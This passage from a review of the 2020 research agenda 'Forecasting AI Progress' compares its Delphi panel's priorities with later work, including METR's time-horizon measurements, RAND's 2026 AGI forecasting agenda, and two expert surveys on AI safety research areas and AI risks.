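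Only two panel members rated item response theory, and both gave it a 3 for importance. The facilitators had used the term to replace a longer description from the first round, and the authors suspected that many participants didn't understand it. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later used an item response theory model to place many benchmarks and AI systems on a single scale. Researchers can then trace progress over periods longer than any one benchmark stays useful, provided that enough systems have been tested on more than one benchmark.

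### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. METR estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty. Time horizons are easier to interpret than benchmark scores, and forecasters use them widely. The forecasting model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) originally relied on them to predict when AI could replace a leading company's programmers.

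Extrapolations of this measure also depend heavily on which trend is used. In January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explained that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra guessed 24 hours, to allow for a possible recent acceleration. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly three and a half months for 2025 alone. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 50 hours by the end of 2026.

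By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had since joined METR, called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. The strongest models could do nearly all the tasks, so the test could no longer distinguish well between them.

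METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires more reliable success. In April 2026, when the best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, LEAP's experts expected the best to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Forecasts that decision makers can use

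Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed studying how the content and presentation of forecasts affect their usefulness for decisions. One project would show policy professionals and executives old technology forecasts and ask which would have been useful to them. Another would present forecasts through different kinds of scenarios (structured accounts of how the future might unfold) and compare their effects on the audience. Researchers could test whether people respond differently when they already know the subject, trust the presenter's intentions or find the scenario plausible.

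The authors also worried about how people understand probabilities. They recommended reviewing known failures in communicating probabilities and suggested borrowing methods from climate and natural-disaster forecasting, where experts regularly explain uncertain dangers to people who must act.

According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, decision makers have historically made too little use of forecasts, partly because a probability alone doesn't show how their choices would change the outcome. Conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else happens first, could help. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to accelerate threefold if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median answers were 20.5% for experts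 and 18% for superforecasters. Success on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would change their forecasts little, since many already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

An official could use such answers to decide which test results should trigger a policy review. The answers don't show what any policy would achieve, because they are conditional on a test result rather than a government's choice. METR also didn't measure whether the forecasts changed anyone's decisions, so the panel's second-highest-ranked question remains largely unanswered.

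### Low-rated items that later mattered

The panel gave a low importance score, 3.34, to the question "What impact does NLP have on AI capabilities?" NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language. Even in 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the score interesting because language systems were progressing rapidly, but they noted that participants tended to prefer general questions to specific ones. Within about three years of the panel's scoring, large language models had become central to AI.

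The score is weak evidence that the panel failed to foresee the success of language models. It is only about one standard error below the average for all questions, and the nine raters disagreed widely. They were also rating a topic for forecasting research, not predicting which technology would succeed, so a rater could have expected language models to do very well and still thought the question too vague to study.

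Other low-rated items have also proved useful. The question of how to collect data on human performance for comparison with machines scored 3.52, and METR's time horizons depend on such data. Forecasting tournaments scored 2.99, yet one tournament has supplied some of the best evidence on validation, the panel's top priority. With 67 items on the two lists, some low-rated ones were bound to look better later. In each of these cases, though, at least one expert had recognised the subject's value in the first round, which the average scores don't show.

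## Who has used the paper and its approach

Later work on the agenda's questions may not have been influenced by the paper, because anyone who tries to forecast AI soon runs into the same problems, such as how to tell whether a forecast is good. Some of that work also began before the manuscript appeared. Open Philanthropy, for example, commissioned its forecasting questions the year before.

### Early readers and a later citation

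The authors announced the manuscript in a forum post in 2020 and asked for comments, planning to submit it to the journal about a month later. One reader, who had never heard of the Delphi method, welcomed the concrete questions but thought that making progress on them might be the harder step. An author agreed, said that work on a few parts had begun within another project, and invited people to collaborate on others. Readers also complained that the score tables were blurry images and that they couldn't copy the numbers, so an author posted sharper versions.

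Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine learning researchers for a paper also titled *Forecasting AI Progress*. In their opening paragraph, they cite the journal version of the agenda as background, along with an article by Whittlestone and Clark, to support the point that governing AI well requires understanding and monitoring its progress. Charlie Giattino coauthored both the survey and the agenda. Zhang and colleagues ran the survey in late 2019, before the agenda was published, so it can't have been an attempt to carry out the agenda.

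Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought surveys were probably more useful for short- and medium-term forecasts than for AI timelines. The survey by Zhang and colleagues bears on this opinion. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, but individual answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. People who named the year in which the chance would reach a given level gave timelines about 57% shorter than people who estimated the chance by a given year, a difference large enough to make the 2060 date hard to use for planning.

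### RAND's 2026 agenda

RAND, the organisation where Delphi began, published its own agenda for AI forecasting in 2026. In it, Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The table pairs each of their eight recommendations with the closest item from the 2020 study and that item's importance score, though some pairs match only loosely.

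| RAND's recommendation | Closest item in 2020 | What RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| Use forecasts to construct scenarios | Most probable scenarios (4.11) | Planning for serious scenarios even if they are unlikely |
| Prepare to adapt as evidence arrives | Using forecasts to reduce risks (4.04) | Specific events that should trigger a rethink |
| Link forecasts to choices | Informing decision makers (4.54) | Forecasts of what would happen under different policies |
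| Use more varied methods | Hybrid methods (4.52) | Recruiting historians, cognitive scientists and others |
| Test influential models | Validating forecasts (4.62) | Independent critics who attack the models' assumptions |
| Keep evaluating AI's capabilities | Quality of a benchmark's signal (4.20) | Frequently renewed questions and secret test sets |
| Monitor progress more often | Most useful indicators (4.10) | Real-time tracking that can detect sudden jumps |
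| Monitor how far AI automates AI research | None | Standard measurements inside AI companies |

The two agendas are closest on validation, the 2020 panel's top priority. The panel asked how to check forecasts of AI progress in general. RAND's target is narrower, as Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test a few models, mostly based on trends in computing power, that already influence expectations and investment. They compare this testing to the scrutiny that climate models and economic projections receive.

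The agendas differ on scenarios. "Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" asks which scenarios are most likely, while RAND warns planners against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. Governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and RAND thinks they should prepare for advanced AI the same way, including the possibility that it arrives very soon. The 2020 list included a similar idea, a "minimum viable timeline" for decision makers, with a 10% chance of strong AI as the example. The panel gave it 3.00 for importance, tied for the lowest score of any question, but the eight raters disagreed widely and the phrase may have confused some of them.

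RAND also wants more forecasts of intermediate milestones, much as the 2020 panel wanted to break AI into targets that are easier to forecast. It suggests getting these forecasts from forecasting tournaments, a method the panel rated well below average.

The clearest addition by Sarma and colleagues is the automation of AI research. They call it the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability, because AI systems that speed up AI research could help produce their own successors. They suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of this research. None of the 38 questions in the 2020 study covers this. The nearest item is a method, "immersive observation of AI labs", which the panel considered slightly more important than the average method (3.84) but one of the least feasible (3.03).

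RAND sees a similar obstacle. Outsiders can judge the extent of automation only from indirect signs, and a company that publishes its figures may help competitors or draw regulators' attention. The report therefore proposes that companies agree on common measurements, perhaps through voluntary commitments or a government-organised arrangement.

None of RAND's eight recommendations covers forecasts that could do harm if published, a question the 2020 panel rated 4.17.

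The overlap is only modest evidence that the 2020 panel chose well. RAND didn't poll experts, so it has no scores to compare with the panel's. Large language models also wrote most of the report's text, partly from their training data, while the researchers supplied the outline, checked the claims and made the main decisions. That data may have included the 2020 paper or later work that drew on it, so the two agendas may not be fully independent.

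### Two later surveys of priorities

Other researchers have since used similar designs to set priorities for AI safety. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked experts which areas of technical research on AI reliability and security deserved funding. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used a Delphi study to compare 24 kinds of risk.

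| | 2020 study | O'Brien and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave ratings | 12 | 53 | 272, of whom 214 finished |
| Rounds of rating | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Items | 38 questions, 29 methods | 105 research areas | 24 risks |
| Main ratings | Importance and feasibility, 1 to 5 | Importance and tractability, 1 to 5 | Probabilities of five levels of harm |
| People rating each item | 2 to 11 | 3 to 16, after exclusions | 34 to 163 |
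| Skipped items | Left blank; all averages reported | Left blank or marked "I don't know"; 29 areas excluded | Experts rated only risks they knew about |

Neither study cites the 2020 paper. O'Brien and colleagues say their method was inspired by a 2023 survey on AI safety and governance from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Saeri and colleagues cite the older literature on Delphi. The one personal link is David Manheim, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda and is among the 2026 study's contributing authors, many of whom were on its panel. His involvement doesn't show that the earlier design influenced the later one.

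### Rating 105 research areas

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and about one in ten took part. Participants chose the broad categories they knew and then rated the research areas within them. They scored an area high on importance if they agreed that solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They scored it high on tractability if they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

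The survey avoids several weaknesses of the 2020 design. The researchers gave participants a short description of each area, which should have reduced misunderstandings, and presented items in random order. They also left out any area with two or fewer ratings on either scale, whereas the 2020 tables include averages from only two people.

The exclusions left large gaps, though. They removed every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as all research on the safety of systems other than language models. They also removed tests of whether AI can automate AI research, the subject RAND later stressed. These areas are missing because too few participants rated them, so their absence doesn't show how important they are.

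The researchers ranked the remaining 76 areas by a "promise" score out of 25, calculated by multiplying average importance by average tractability. Predicting which new abilities will emerge as AI models grow, a forecasting topic, scored highest at 21.25. Tests for dangerous capabilities also scored well, and theoretical work on how deep learning functions came last.

Predicting new abilities ranks first, but its position is no more secure than that of hybrid methods in 2020. Only three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5, while four rated its tractability. If the person who skipped importance had given it a 3, the average would have been 4.5 and the promise score 4.5 × 4.25, or about 19.1. The topic would then have fallen to joint fourth.

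Averages from small groups are more likely to be extreme, because one or two raters can shift them a lot. Four of the top five areas, and all of the bottom four, had only three or four raters on each scale. The sixth-place result, for research on detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities in AI models, is more reliable. It scored 18.59 from sixteen raters, who disagreed little.

Multiplying the 2020 scores in the same way also changes which kinds of project rank highest. Validating forecasts stays first, narrowly ahead of how to aggregate and report metrics (17.7 against 17.6). But how to inform decision makers, second for importance, falls to ninth because the panel considered it only about as feasible as the average question. A funder with $10 million to spend might reasonably prefer the combined ranking. The importance scores are probably a better guide for a government that can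 support a difficult project for a decade, and O'Brien and colleagues separately list the areas that scored well on importance but poorly on tractability.

### A larger Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues followed the classical Delphi procedure much more closely. Experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, after seeing the group's answers and reasons.

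Asking experts to revise their scores, which the 2020 study did not do, need not drive many of them away. The larger study kept 79% of its experts through three rounds, almost the same share as the 2020 study kept through two. Its organisers reduced the work by filling in each person's earlier answers automatically, and the chance to become a contributing author may also have helped.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. This let them show their uncertainty, which they couldn't do with a single score from 1 to 5. An expert who expects moderate harm and one who expects either almost nothing or a disaster might both choose a 3, but they would divide the points differently.

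The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. They estimated that five risks would stay above 10% even with practical, cost-effective precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The experts considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI.

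These probabilities are high, but less alarming than the word "catastrophe" suggests, because a financial loss of over $100 billion would count as one, as would more than a million deaths. The experts were specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried and less accurate than practised forecasters. A bigger panel would make the average more stable, but it would not correct a bias that most members share.

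The larger panel also didn't identify a clear top risk, because adding more experts doesn't help rank risks that experts consider about equally serious. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. The estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, with 95% intervals about ten percentage points wide.

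People rated only the risks they knew about, so a different group judged each risk, much as different people filled in different cells in the 2020 study. Saeri and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking everyone to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and concentration of power came second. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity. The difference could reflect who answered each question, or harms that the severity scale captured poorly. The 2020 study had no common question that could reveal such a difference.

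The researchers also defined consensus, which the 2020 authors did not. At least 90% of ratings of vulnerability or responsibility had to fall within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to match it exactly. The paper gives that share as more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in the supplement. Experts agreed most about who was extremely vulnerable and least about who was moderately so.

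Participants in the 2020 study rated feasibility as well as importance, which is one advantage it has over this larger study. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, and they suggest another Delphi study to find out which precautions would be effective and practical.
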